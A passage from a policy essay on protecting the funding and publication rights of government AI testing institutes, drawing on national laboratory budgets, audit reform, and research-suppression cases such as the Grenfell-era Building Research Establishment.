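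Core money is harder to trace, though. EPSRC's reviewers had trouble working out how the Turing had spent its core grant, and taxpayers are entitled to a clearer account. A funder can also turn core money into project money by listing what it expects in return. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for the US centre. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that put the centre's current funding at $15 million, divides the request into an $11 million base and $16 million for an expansion, which would cover rapid testing of advanced systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. These purposes are sensible, but if the centre hires permanent staff with the $16 million, a later administration that lost interest in one of them could also remove the people working on it. An institute is safer if core money pays its permanent testers and project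 money pays for extra work that particular departments want.

### A protected share

A funder can agree to set aside part of the budget for safety work, or for research that the scientists choose themselves. The US national laboratories have set aside money for scientist-chosen research for decades, under the name laboratory-directed research and development. The Atomic Energy Commission started the practice because it thought the laboratories needed some freedom to keep up with new science and retain their best people.

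The laboratory adds a percentage to the cost of the work its customers buy, as it would for any overhead. Researchers propose projects, panels of colleagues and managers judge them, and the director chooses among them. The Energy Department must approve each project before it begins.

The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* requires the energy secretary to give the national security laboratories between 5% and 7% of their national security funds for these programs. The other laboratories have a ceiling of 6% and no minimum. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) puts spending at $1.01 billion on 2,648 projects, or 4.25% of the 17 laboratories' costs. The share was 4.22% the year before, according to the Department's *FY 2024 DOE LDRD Report to Congress* (2026).

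| Laboratory | Share of costs, 2025 | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 5.92% | 177 |
| Los Alamos | 5.54% | 227 |
| Sandia | 5.48% | 265 |
| Oak Ridge | 3.07% | 65 |
| Fermilab | 0.74% | 3 |
| All 17 laboratories | 4.25% | 1,007 |

Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three weapons laboratories, spent two-thirds of the money. The other 14 averaged 2.9%, less than half of what the law allows. The weapons laboratories spent more to help them recruit. Universities do not teach nuclear weapon design, so the laboratories used these projects to attract young scientists and later moved some of them to weapons work. The legal minimum does not explain the difference, because the weapons laboratories were already spending more than 5% in the late 1990s, when the law set only a ceiling.

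The minimum matters more when someone wants to cut spending. For the 2000 financial year, Congress lowered the ceiling from 6% to 4%. Spending at the nine main laboratories fell from $280.6 million to $197.3 million, according to GAO's *Better Performance Reporting Could Aid Oversight of Laboratory-Directed R&D Program* (2001). The weapons laboratories accounted for about nine-tenths of the drop because most of the others had already been spending less than 4%. Congress raised the ceiling again the next year, but that did little to help scientists in the middle of three-year projects. Congress added the 5% minimum in 2015. It binds the energy secretary, but Congress could still override it in a spending act.

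This arrangement protects scientists' choice of subject but does not specifically protect safety work. A laboratory director who wanted to please the department could spend the whole sum on the department's favourite topic. The department's right to approve each project is also a means of pressure, even if officials use it only to check that projects follow the rules.

Any rule that reserves a share of the budget for safety research would need to define "safety research" carefully. Otherwise managers could meet it by funding software that uses AI to guard a power station. The rule would also need to set a minimum in pounds or dollars. An institute with a budget of £20 million that must spend 25% on safety research would spend £5 million. If a minister cut the budget to £12 million, the institute could still meet the 25% requirement while spending £2 million less on safety research.

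The drawback is weaker accountability, because nobody can easily move the money to something more urgent or tell whether it was well spent. GAO found that every project it examined met the department's guidelines. But some laboratories reported five measures of performance and others more than a dozen, so Congress had no consistent way to judge the programme.

### Several funders and a reserve

The chance to say no to a funder depends on how long an institute could survive without its money. Take an invented institute that costs £20 million a year, gets 80% of its income from one funder and holds £4 million in reserve. If that funder leaves, the institute is short of £16 million a year, and the reserve runs out in three months:

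months = 12 × reserve ÷ (annual cost × lost funder's share) = 12 × 4 ÷ (20 × 0.8) = 3

Three months is barely enough to consult staff about redundancies and give them notice, so the trustees would probably do as they were told. If the largest funder supplied 40% of the institute's income and the reserve were £8 million, the reserve would cover the £8 million gap for a year. That is long enough to apply for other grants, or at least to finish and publish the studies under way.

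| Largest funder's share | £4 million reserve | £8 million reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 months | 6 months |
| 40% | 6 months | 12 months |

The calculation assumes that the institute keeps spending as before, though a sensible board would start cutting at once and make the reserve last longer. It also assumes that the other funders stay. If a second funder, part of the same government, supplies 30% and both leave, the gap is £14 million and the £8 million reserve lasts about seven months. So the number of funders matters less than the number of people who could order them to leave. The Turing had two large public sources of income, and the government could influence both.

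Having several funders also has drawbacks. Each wants its own reports and has its own priorities, and managers spend more time writing bids. If the institute declines, each funder may assume that another is dealing with it. A reserve draws a different complaint, that £8 million in the bank is public money nobody is spending on research. A funder can use that complaint to undo the protection the reserve gives, by cutting the next grant on the grounds that the institute can manage without the money.

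Government units generally cannot save money from one year to the next, so UK AISI and the US centre cannot build a reserve unless the rules change. Congress made an exception for the National Energy Technology Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, by allowing a special account for research the laboratory chooses. Money in the account does not expire at the end of the year and needs no further vote. But the energy secretary administers the account and decides whether to put anything in it, so it would be little help in a dispute with the secretary.

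### Where the US centre could find more money

IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do everything that President Trump's AI Action Plan assigns it. The simplest source is a larger appropriation from Congress. Failing that, IFP suggests ways the administration could support the centre without Congress. NIST could draw on its main research account of about $1.1 billion, since its leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. The Commerce Department could use its fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre or lend it staff.

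Some of these sources would withstand pressure much better than others. NIST's leaders can move money to the centre this year and move it away next year, without a vote in Congress to draw attention to the change. A one-off fund cannot sustain permanent posts. Sales to other agencies may be worth more than the stopgap IFP considers them, because agencies that need a body's answers have a reason to defend it. The nuclear weapons agency kept JASON going in 2019 for that reason. However, all the agencies answer to one president, so their orders would help protect the centre from a hostile commerce secretary but not from a hostile White House.

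IFP also wants Congress to pass the EPIC Act, which would create a NIST foundation. This nonprofit would sit outside the government and could take money from companies and charities to spend on projects that support NIST. In an earlier paper, IFP listed what such a foundation could do, including attracting top scientists and responding quickly to new technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* picks out two of IFP's ideas that bear on AI testing: a fellowship that could compete with AI companies for talent, and quick fundraising for "rapid capability evaluations". The foundation could therefore help with pay and speed, both serious problems for the centre.

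The foundation would help less with independence. IFP says the centre would still need appropriations for its core work, so a president could still stop that work. An administration could also cut the centre's appropriation by whatever the foundation raised. The donors best able to pay are the companies whose models the centre tests.

This has gone wrong in medical research. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health ended a planned $100 million trial of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had agreed to fund most of it through the NIH's own foundation. An internal inquiry had found that NIH staff courted the companies while the trial was being planned, and that the design favoured finding that alcohol was beneficial. A NIST foundation could reduce this danger by refusing money for evaluations from any company the centre tests, though it would then raise less.

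### Letting the industry pay

AI companies have more money than any testing body needs, and a minister cannot cut fees that companies pay directly to that body. Fees that pass through the government offer less protection. The US nuclear regulator, for example, charges the companies it oversees for most of its costs, but Congress still decides how much it may spend.

In private testing, the company usually hires the tester. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites the energy company Enron, which hired Arthur Andersen to audit its accounts. Arthur Andersen was also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees, and it ignored signs of fraud. Several American proposals for AI would keep this arrangement. One is the FRONTIER Act, which succeeded the draft Great American AI Act in July 2026 and, like it, would require the largest developers to hire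 licensed auditors. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically choose and pay their auditors under such schemes.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 28 September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose to break that link. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse between the companies and the auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit audit firms that applied and met minimum standards. Companies that chose to join would pay a fee to help finance the auditors. When a company needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign an accredited firm, so the company could not choose a lenient one, and a firm would not lose its next job for reporting bad news.

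Garcia and Siegel Singh want the government to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself, partly because they expect federal agencies to become more partisan after *Trump v. Slaughter*. A president could presumably dismiss the head of a federal clearinghouse too, and a compliant successor could withdraw accreditation from firms that displeased the White House. But the new head would have to do this to several firms, each with its own staff and lawyers, which would be harder than telling one government unit to stop publishing.

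There is good evidence that changing who picks and pays the auditor can work. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have their pollution audited, and factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. According to 3ie, an organisation that promotes evaluations of development programmes, researchers ran an experiment with 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned auditors to 233 of them under a new system. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and an independent agency revisited some plants to check their readings. In the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

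Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that random assignment would have been enough without the checks and the bonus. The checks may be hard to copy for AI. An inspector can measure a chimney again and compare the result with the auditor's, but if an auditor reports that a model will not deceive its operators, a second tester may have no agreed way to show that the report is wrong. Gujarat's factories also had to be audited, whereas AI companies could stay out of the clearinghouse. A company that feared a strict auditor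 might not join, or might leave after its first bad report. An opt-in scheme needs to give companies a reason to stay, such as a rule that the government buys only from members.

### Does industry money exchange one dependence for another?

Critics of industry funding say that a body that uses it to gain independence from ministers will end up serving companies. The argument intensified in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for advanced AI. He modelled it on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds to supervise its own members under a federal regulator. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compared such funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose products they rated. FINRA tries to prevent capture by giving public members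 a majority on its board. But according to the same article, concerns persist about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest shift and draw the board away from the public's priorities.

A clearinghouse prevents any one company from rewarding its auditor, but the companies as a group would still supply the money. They could lobby for lower fees or threaten to leave together. They would also be reluctant to pay for tests of harms that embarrass them but don't threaten anyone's security. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Ministers in both countries have already dropped discrimination testing, and it could easily be left out again.

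The best reply is to limit what industry can pay for. Nguyen and colleagues would keep company money out of writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Companies would also sign multi-year agreements to provide money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Work on privacy and other rights would have protected funding.

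The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, set out rules for auditors in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published ten days before the clearinghouse proposal and signed by more than 100 people. Under its conditions, AI companies may not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings, and the evaluators keep full editorial control. The ban on other business would have ruled out Arthur Andersen's consulting fees, which neutral assignment of auditors might not have done.

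These safeguards address much of the objection, because a fixed levy from many companies gives each of them far less power than a client has over an auditor it hired. Public money is still needed, because if companies may not pay for the standards, governments or charities must, and few charities could do so for long. The Institute for Law & AI suggests imposing discipline in a different way, by making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own capital, so it would want an honest assessment. This works for losses an insurer can survive, but in a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it, the insurer would lose no more than its capital, however great the damage. Insurers also have no particular reason to publish what they learn.

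A clearinghouse would not replace a government institute either, since private auditors normally lack the classified information needed to test for nuclear and some biological risks. It could keep other testing going if a minister closed the institute or changed its remit. That would make closure less damaging, and perhaps also easier for the minister to defend.

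## Securing the right to publish

Secure funding lets an institute keep testing models, but the public gains little if the results stay inside a department. In June 2026, officials told the US centre to stop publishing reports on the models it evaluated, although it still had its budget and was still evaluating models. The right to publish therefore needs its own protection, which no statute provides for either the US centre or UK AISI.

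### How a funder keeps findings private

The most direct method is a clause in the research contract. For *Missing Evidence*, Sedley (2016) investigated research that British government departments commission from outsiders, and heard that contracts usually say permission to publish "shall not be unreasonably withheld". Researchers can cite this clause if a department refuses permission, though few universities would sue a customer over whether a refusal was unreasonable. By contrast, the contract for a 2013 study of food banks suggested that the department owned the results and could block publication without giving reasons.

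Most funders also want to read a paper before it comes out. A month is reasonable, but a review with no end date can block a paper without anyone refusing it. In Britain a finished report may have to wait for a slot on "the Grid", the timetable of announcements that the prime minister's advisers control. Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, told Sedley that a 200-page report on mental health was held up because two of its pages, on recession and depression, clashed with a speech on the economy.

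A funder can also limit what testers publish by narrowing the work it funds. If a contract covers only whether a model helps with cyberattacks, the testers will have no findings about its medical advice. The contract may also stop them from explaining what their results mean for policy.

Classification restricts publication more strongly than any contract can, because a scientist who publishes classified material may go to prison. AI testers often need classified information to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, so another agency may have to agree before they can publish even a summary.

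Self-censorship, in which researchers comply before anyone asks them to, leaves the least evidence. After Arthur Tamplin lost most of his staff at Livermore, any colleague with an awkward result had a good reason to leave it out of the first draft.

### How often researchers report interference

The main evidence on how often funders interfere with publication comes from surveys. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers who had published 208 trials of programmes on diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking, alcohol and drugs. They asked whether the trial's funder had done any of seven things, such as delaying a report until after an election or asking for different conclusions. Asking about individual trials is more precise than asking about whole careers.

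Researchers from 104 trials replied, a response rate of 50%. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one such event. The most common, reported by nine, was a funder's reluctance to see an unfavourable result published.

The true rate would be 9% if none of the authors who didn't reply had experienced interference, and 59% if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues think 18% is too low, because a sample of published trials can't include any that funders suppressed completely. They are right about that gap, but people with a grievance may also be more likely to answer such a survey, which would raise the figure. The questionnaire also didn't establish whether "reluctance" meant a ban or only an email expressing disappointment.

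Interference occurred in 28% of trials funded by general government bodies, such as health departments, and 19% of those funded by dedicated research agencies. These percentages are based on nine and five cases respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It only weakly supports the idea that research councils protect publication better than departments do.

McCrabb and colleagues also cite two Australian surveys. In the first, 21% of public health researchers said that a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in five and a half years. In the second, which covered ecologists and conservation scientists, 34% of those in government reported suppression, compared with 5% of those in universities. This gap suggests that a scientist's employer may matter more than the source of the grant, which is relevant to UK AISI because its testers are civil servants.

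The largest survey comes from Canada, where Stephen Harper's government had restricted federal scientists' contact with journalists. In June 2013 the scientists' union, PIPSC, had a polling firm survey 15,398 members, and 4,069 (26%) replied, according to Research Money's *Majority of federal scientists say they are not allowed to speak freely*. The union published the results as *The Big Chill*. About 24% of respondents said that someone had asked them to exclude findings from a report, and 37% said that they had been prevented from answering journalists' questions about their field. Almost half knew of cases in which their department had suppressed information, according to CityNews' *Government scientists feel muzzled, advice ignored, according to union survey* (2013).

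The last figure is weak evidence of how many cases there were, because hundreds of people may have heard about the same one. The union was also in open conflict with the government, and angry members were probably more likely to reply. The survey's stated margin of error, 1.6 percentage points, covers only chance and not this bias. Still, 24% of those who replied, about 980 people, reported being asked to leave findings out. That is a lot of people, and they would make up 6% of all the scientists invited even if nobody who ignored the survey had been asked.

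After Harper lost the 2015 election, his successor, Justin Trudeau, told his science minister to ensure that "scientists are able to speak freely about their work", in a letter quoted in PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science*. Federal science departments later adopted integrity policies that let scientists discuss their own research in public. A later study, described in The Conversation's *Canadian scientists are still being muzzled and that risks undermining climate policy*, found that researchers' ability to communicate was improving, but that 92% of the environmental researchers surveyed had experienced some interference. That figure can't be compared with the union's 24% because it includes interference by companies and universities, as well as interference with the research itself. A right to talk to journalists is of limited use to an AI tester whose findings are classified.

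### Delay and lost records in Britain

The charity Sense about Science set up an inquiry after press reports that ministers were withholding awkward research. Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal court judge and a trustee of the charity, conducted it by examining particular cases instead of surveying researchers. He found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research permanently, but good evidence that they had delayed its publication.

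The food banks study shows why delay matters. A steering committee of officials approved it in June 2013. The next month a welfare minister, Lord Freud, argued that more people were using food banks because there were more food banks. The study instead linked food bank use to sudden financial crises, often connected with changes to benefits. The environment department did not publish it until February 2014 and blamed the review process for the delay. The researchers said that the first peer review had been positive and that concerns about the effect on policy came afterwards.

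In another case, the Home Office asked the University of Bristol whether raising the minimum age for a marriage visa would deter forced marriages. It disliked the report and did not publish it, citing the quality of the first draft, but the researchers were able to publish it independently in 2007. The home secretary raised the age anyway, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against her for lack of robust evidence. Parliament and the public had been able to read the research before the change, which they could not have done if the Home Office had controlled publication.

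Sedley took his nine cases from well-known disputes, so they can't show how often delay happens. One is also weaker evidence of delay than it looks, because the researchers said they had agreed from the outset to publish their study of minimum alcohol prices alongside the government's response. Critics had accused the health department of holding the study back until the day the government rejected the policy.

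His most surprising finding was that many departments did not know what research they had bought. He asked 24 departments and two agencies for a list of their recent studies. Only four departments and both agencies supplied a full list, and by his count ten departments said it would cost too much to find out. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which now works with UK AISI, said it might need 160 working days. Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, thought this would surprise nobody who had worked in government. Incompetence is a less sinister explanation than suppression, but it makes suppression easy because people are unlikely to notice that an unlisted report is missing.

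Sedley therefore recommended a public register of every commissioned study, with a timetable for publication. A year later a minister replied in the House of Lords that departments could already publish their research in one place, the government's website (Hansard, 2017). But departments choose what to put on the website, and a register would also show which studies they had not published.

### The Building Research Establishment before Grenfell

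In June 2017 a fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, deals in part with the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that became a commercial organisation in 1997 and continued to advise the department responsible for building regulations.

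From 1988, the department paid BRE to study real fires and report whether the regulations and official guidance were working. The budget stayed at about £100,000 a year from 2006 to 2017 while costs rose. BRE reported on a few hundred fires a year, mostly from news stories, and could spend about 15 minutes on each. The contract that began in 2012 allowed at most eight site visits a year. The department also made foreign fires a low priority, and BRE paid little attention to a series of cladding fires in the United Arab Emirates.

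The 2012 contract added a condition that BRE's reports must "not contain any policy recommendations". BRE could put recommendations in a separate document if the department requested or agreed to one, but as far as the Inquiry knew, the department never requested one. David Crowder, who later ran the project at BRE, thought the change came from the government's wish to cut regulation. The Inquiry concluded that the department needed independent advice but did not want it.

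A department can reasonably buy facts from a laboratory and make policy itself, but the purpose of this project was to find out whether the guidance worked. By telling BRE not to recommend changes to the guidance, the department ruled out the most useful answer.

The department's restrictions do not explain all of BRE's failures. Every final report on the project from 2001 to 2015 included the same paragraph, which said that the findings "reaffirmed the overall effectiveness" of the regulations and guidance. BRE was using it long before the 2012 condition. It even appeared in a 2005 report that described a fire in Salford, where flames had climbed a 19-storey block through panels that the guidance failed to restrict. In 2010 BRE missed a video of fire spreading up the outside of a London tower, although it was posted online the same day. Both BRE and the department looked for problems that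 occurred often and so gave too little weight to rare, severe fires. The Inquiry thought BRE should have warned the department that its findings were becoming unreliable.

BRE's 1988 guide to cladding warned that the usual small-scale fire tests gave information only about a product's surface. The 2003 edition left the warning out, and the Inquiry thought it likely that commercial considerations contributed. Brian Martin, who co-wrote that edition, denied that he and his co-author had dropped the warning to avoid upsetting the industry. He was splitting his time equally between BRE and the department, which makes it hard to blame either organisation alone.

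The worst failure to publish involved tests the department paid for in 2001 and 2002. BRE tested 11 cladding products sold as "Class 0", the standard in the official guidance, and found that only four met it. One of those four was an aluminium panel with a polyethylene core, the type later used on Grenfell Tower. When BRE lit a fire under a wall built with these panels, the flames reached 20 metres within five minutes, about twice the height of the test rig, and staff had to put the fire out. In its report, BRE noted that the product had met Class 0 but performed badly in other tests, and said the matter might need further consideration. Nobody published the results until after the Inquiry had begun.

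The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no evidence that officials had deliberately hidden the danger, and thought they had shelved the test results and then forgotten them. So a right to publish should not depend on proving intent to suppress. If a rule had required all finished test results to be published after a few months, fire brigades, landlords and MPs could have read these in 2003. No one can know whether that would have prevented the disaster. The department had already declined to adopt the stricter cladding rules that a parliamentary committee publicly recommended in 1999.

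### Publishing the verdict and withholding the method

There was no security reason to keep the cladding tests private. By contrast, a full record of an AI evaluation could help an attacker, but the institute can usually publish its verdict and keep the method secret.

A workable rule would divide each evaluation like this:

| Part of the evaluation | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of the test: which system, which risks, who paid | Everyone | 30 days after the test ends, or on the model's release if that is later |
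| The verdict, judged against a standard set before the test | Everyone | After a review of up to 30 days, or 90 if the developer is fixing a flaw, but not before the model's release |
| The limits: time spent, access given, what nobody tested | Everyone | With the verdict |
| The method: successful requests, technical steps, dangerous answers | The developer, cleared officials and a legislative committee | Never, unless the danger has passed |
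| Each refusal to publish, with the reason | Everyone in summary, the committee in full | Every three months |

The exact periods are a matter of judgement. Software security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw privately and give it ninety days before they publish, whether or not the company has fixed it.

Suppose testers finish work on 1 March on a model already on sale, and find that its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks fail. They send a draft to the developer and to security officials that day. By 31 March, each must either approve it or identify the passages that must be removed. If an official doesn't reply, the institute publishes. If the developer needs time to fix the safeguards, it can have until 30 May. The public then learns that the model failed a test of its cyberattack safeguards, that the testers had two weeks and full access, and that they did not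 test for biological risks.

Reviewers should be allowed to refuse publication only for a short list of reasons, such as a dangerous method, a trade secret, personal data or an intelligence source. Conflict with government policy should not be one of them. The committee's copy of each refusal should name the official responsible, and the refusal should lapse after six months unless someone renews it. A reviewer who only doubts the quality of the work can publish a reply beside it, as Sedley recommended.

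The committee should receive the full version automatically, because it can't request a report it doesn't know exists. In Britain the natural choice is the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already read secret material. It would need the prime minister's agreement to take on UK AISI, and the prime minister can also withhold some information from it. American intelligence committees could do the same job. At least some members of the chosen committee should also have no stake in promoting AI. Otherwise, it may protect testers no better than Congress's Joint Committee protected the Atomic Energy Commission's critics.

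### The rule against the arguments for secrecy

Officials may object that the verdict alone helps attackers by telling them which model to use, which is a fair worry, especially with open-weight models. But attackers can try several models themselves, while a hospital or small business choosing one usually can't test it for hidden weaknesses. If a freely available model gives unusual help with a biological weapon, the institute could publish a vaguer verdict, such as that the model failed a serious safety test, and give the committee the rest.

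Intelligence agencies also fear that an adversary will piece together a secret from several reports that are harmless on their own. That can happen, but the argument can justify withholding almost anything. A reviewer who uses it should have to tell the committee which earlier publications would reveal the secret when combined with the new one.

The hardest objection to answer is that testing is voluntary, so a company that expects a public failure may refuse the next test. In return, the rule lets companies protect trade secrets, correct factual errors and fix flaws before the verdict appears. UK AISI's experience is mildly encouraging, since it publishes more than the US centre and companies still give it their models, although it doesn't always name them. If a company refuses these terms, the institute could announce the refusal, but that will have little effect unless customers or governments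 care. Without a legal right to test, an institute may sometimes have to choose between a private test and no test. If the danger is serious, it should take the private test and say publicly that it has agreed to keep the result private.

Early results can also cause needless alarm, as the Idaho reactor tests of 1970 did. This risk is a reason to publish a test's limitations alongside its results rather than withhold both.

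The economist Jonathan Portes told Sedley that ministers would commission much less research if they knew it would be published automatically. Sedley answered that departments with public registers are among the most active in research. This is weak evidence, because a department that does a lot of research has more reason to build a register, and a register does not force anyone to publish. Portes's solution was better. He wanted independent evaluation offices that had budgets fixed for three to five years, chose what they studied and reported to parliamentary committees. For AI, a legal duty to test every model above a stated level of capability would have a similar effect, since a minister could not avoid a bad result by declining to ask for the test.

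### A checklist of contract terms

| Term to include | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The researchers may publish unless the funder objects in writing | A funder that owns the results and need not explain itself |
| The review lasts 30 days, with one extension, and silence counts as consent | Endless redrafting |
| The contract lists the only permitted reasons for an objection | Refusals to avoid embarrassment |
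| The funder may remove a passage, leaving a visible gap, but may not reword a finding | Softened conclusions |
| The authors may say what their findings mean for rules and guidance | The condition imposed on BRE in 2012 |
| A public register lists the study on the day it starts, with a due date | Lost and forgotten reports |
| The budget pays for a stated number of full investigations and rises with costs | Fifteen-minute summaries of news stories |
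| If the funder ends the project early, the researchers may publish what they have | Cancellation after a bad early result |
| An independent person settles disputes within a month | Researchers who can't afford to sue |
| The funder may not cut staff or money because of a publication | Retaliation of the kind Tamplin suffered |

McCrabb and colleagues want universities to refuse contracts that let funders interfere, and journals to make authors disclose the terms of their funding. A university that refuses alone may lose the work to a rival that accepts the terms, so a standard contract that all universities insist on would be more effective.

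Contracts can't secure the right to publish for researchers inside a government department, because a department can't sign an enforceable contract with its own unit. UK AISI and the US centre would need a statutory duty to publish, like the one that binds Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility. The next best option is a published protocol. Ministers can ignore it, but journalists and MPs can then cite the broken promise.

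### Early signs that publication is being blocked

The most useful measure is the time between finishing a test and publishing its results. If that grows from two months to seven, something has changed, even if the institute publishes as many papers as before. The cause may be innocent, because harder tests produce longer reports and peer review can be slow. Outsiders should ask for the dates on which each draft went to each reviewer and came back, which would show whether a peer reviewer or a minister's office held it up.

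Reviewers' comments also change when the purpose of the review changes. Reviewers ask for changes to tone or timing instead of correcting facts, and officials begin to make these requests by telephone. Managers may ask authors to move their recommendations into a separate document that nobody then requests. Reports on different subjects may end with the same reassuring paragraph, as BRE's did for 14 years.

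Gaps in the subject matter are easier to see from outside. An institute may stop publishing about domestic models while it continues to publish about foreign ones, or announce a test and never mention it again. It may also cancel conference talks at short notice or remove pages from its website. Former researchers can often say whether they finished a paper that never came out, if their contracts allow it.
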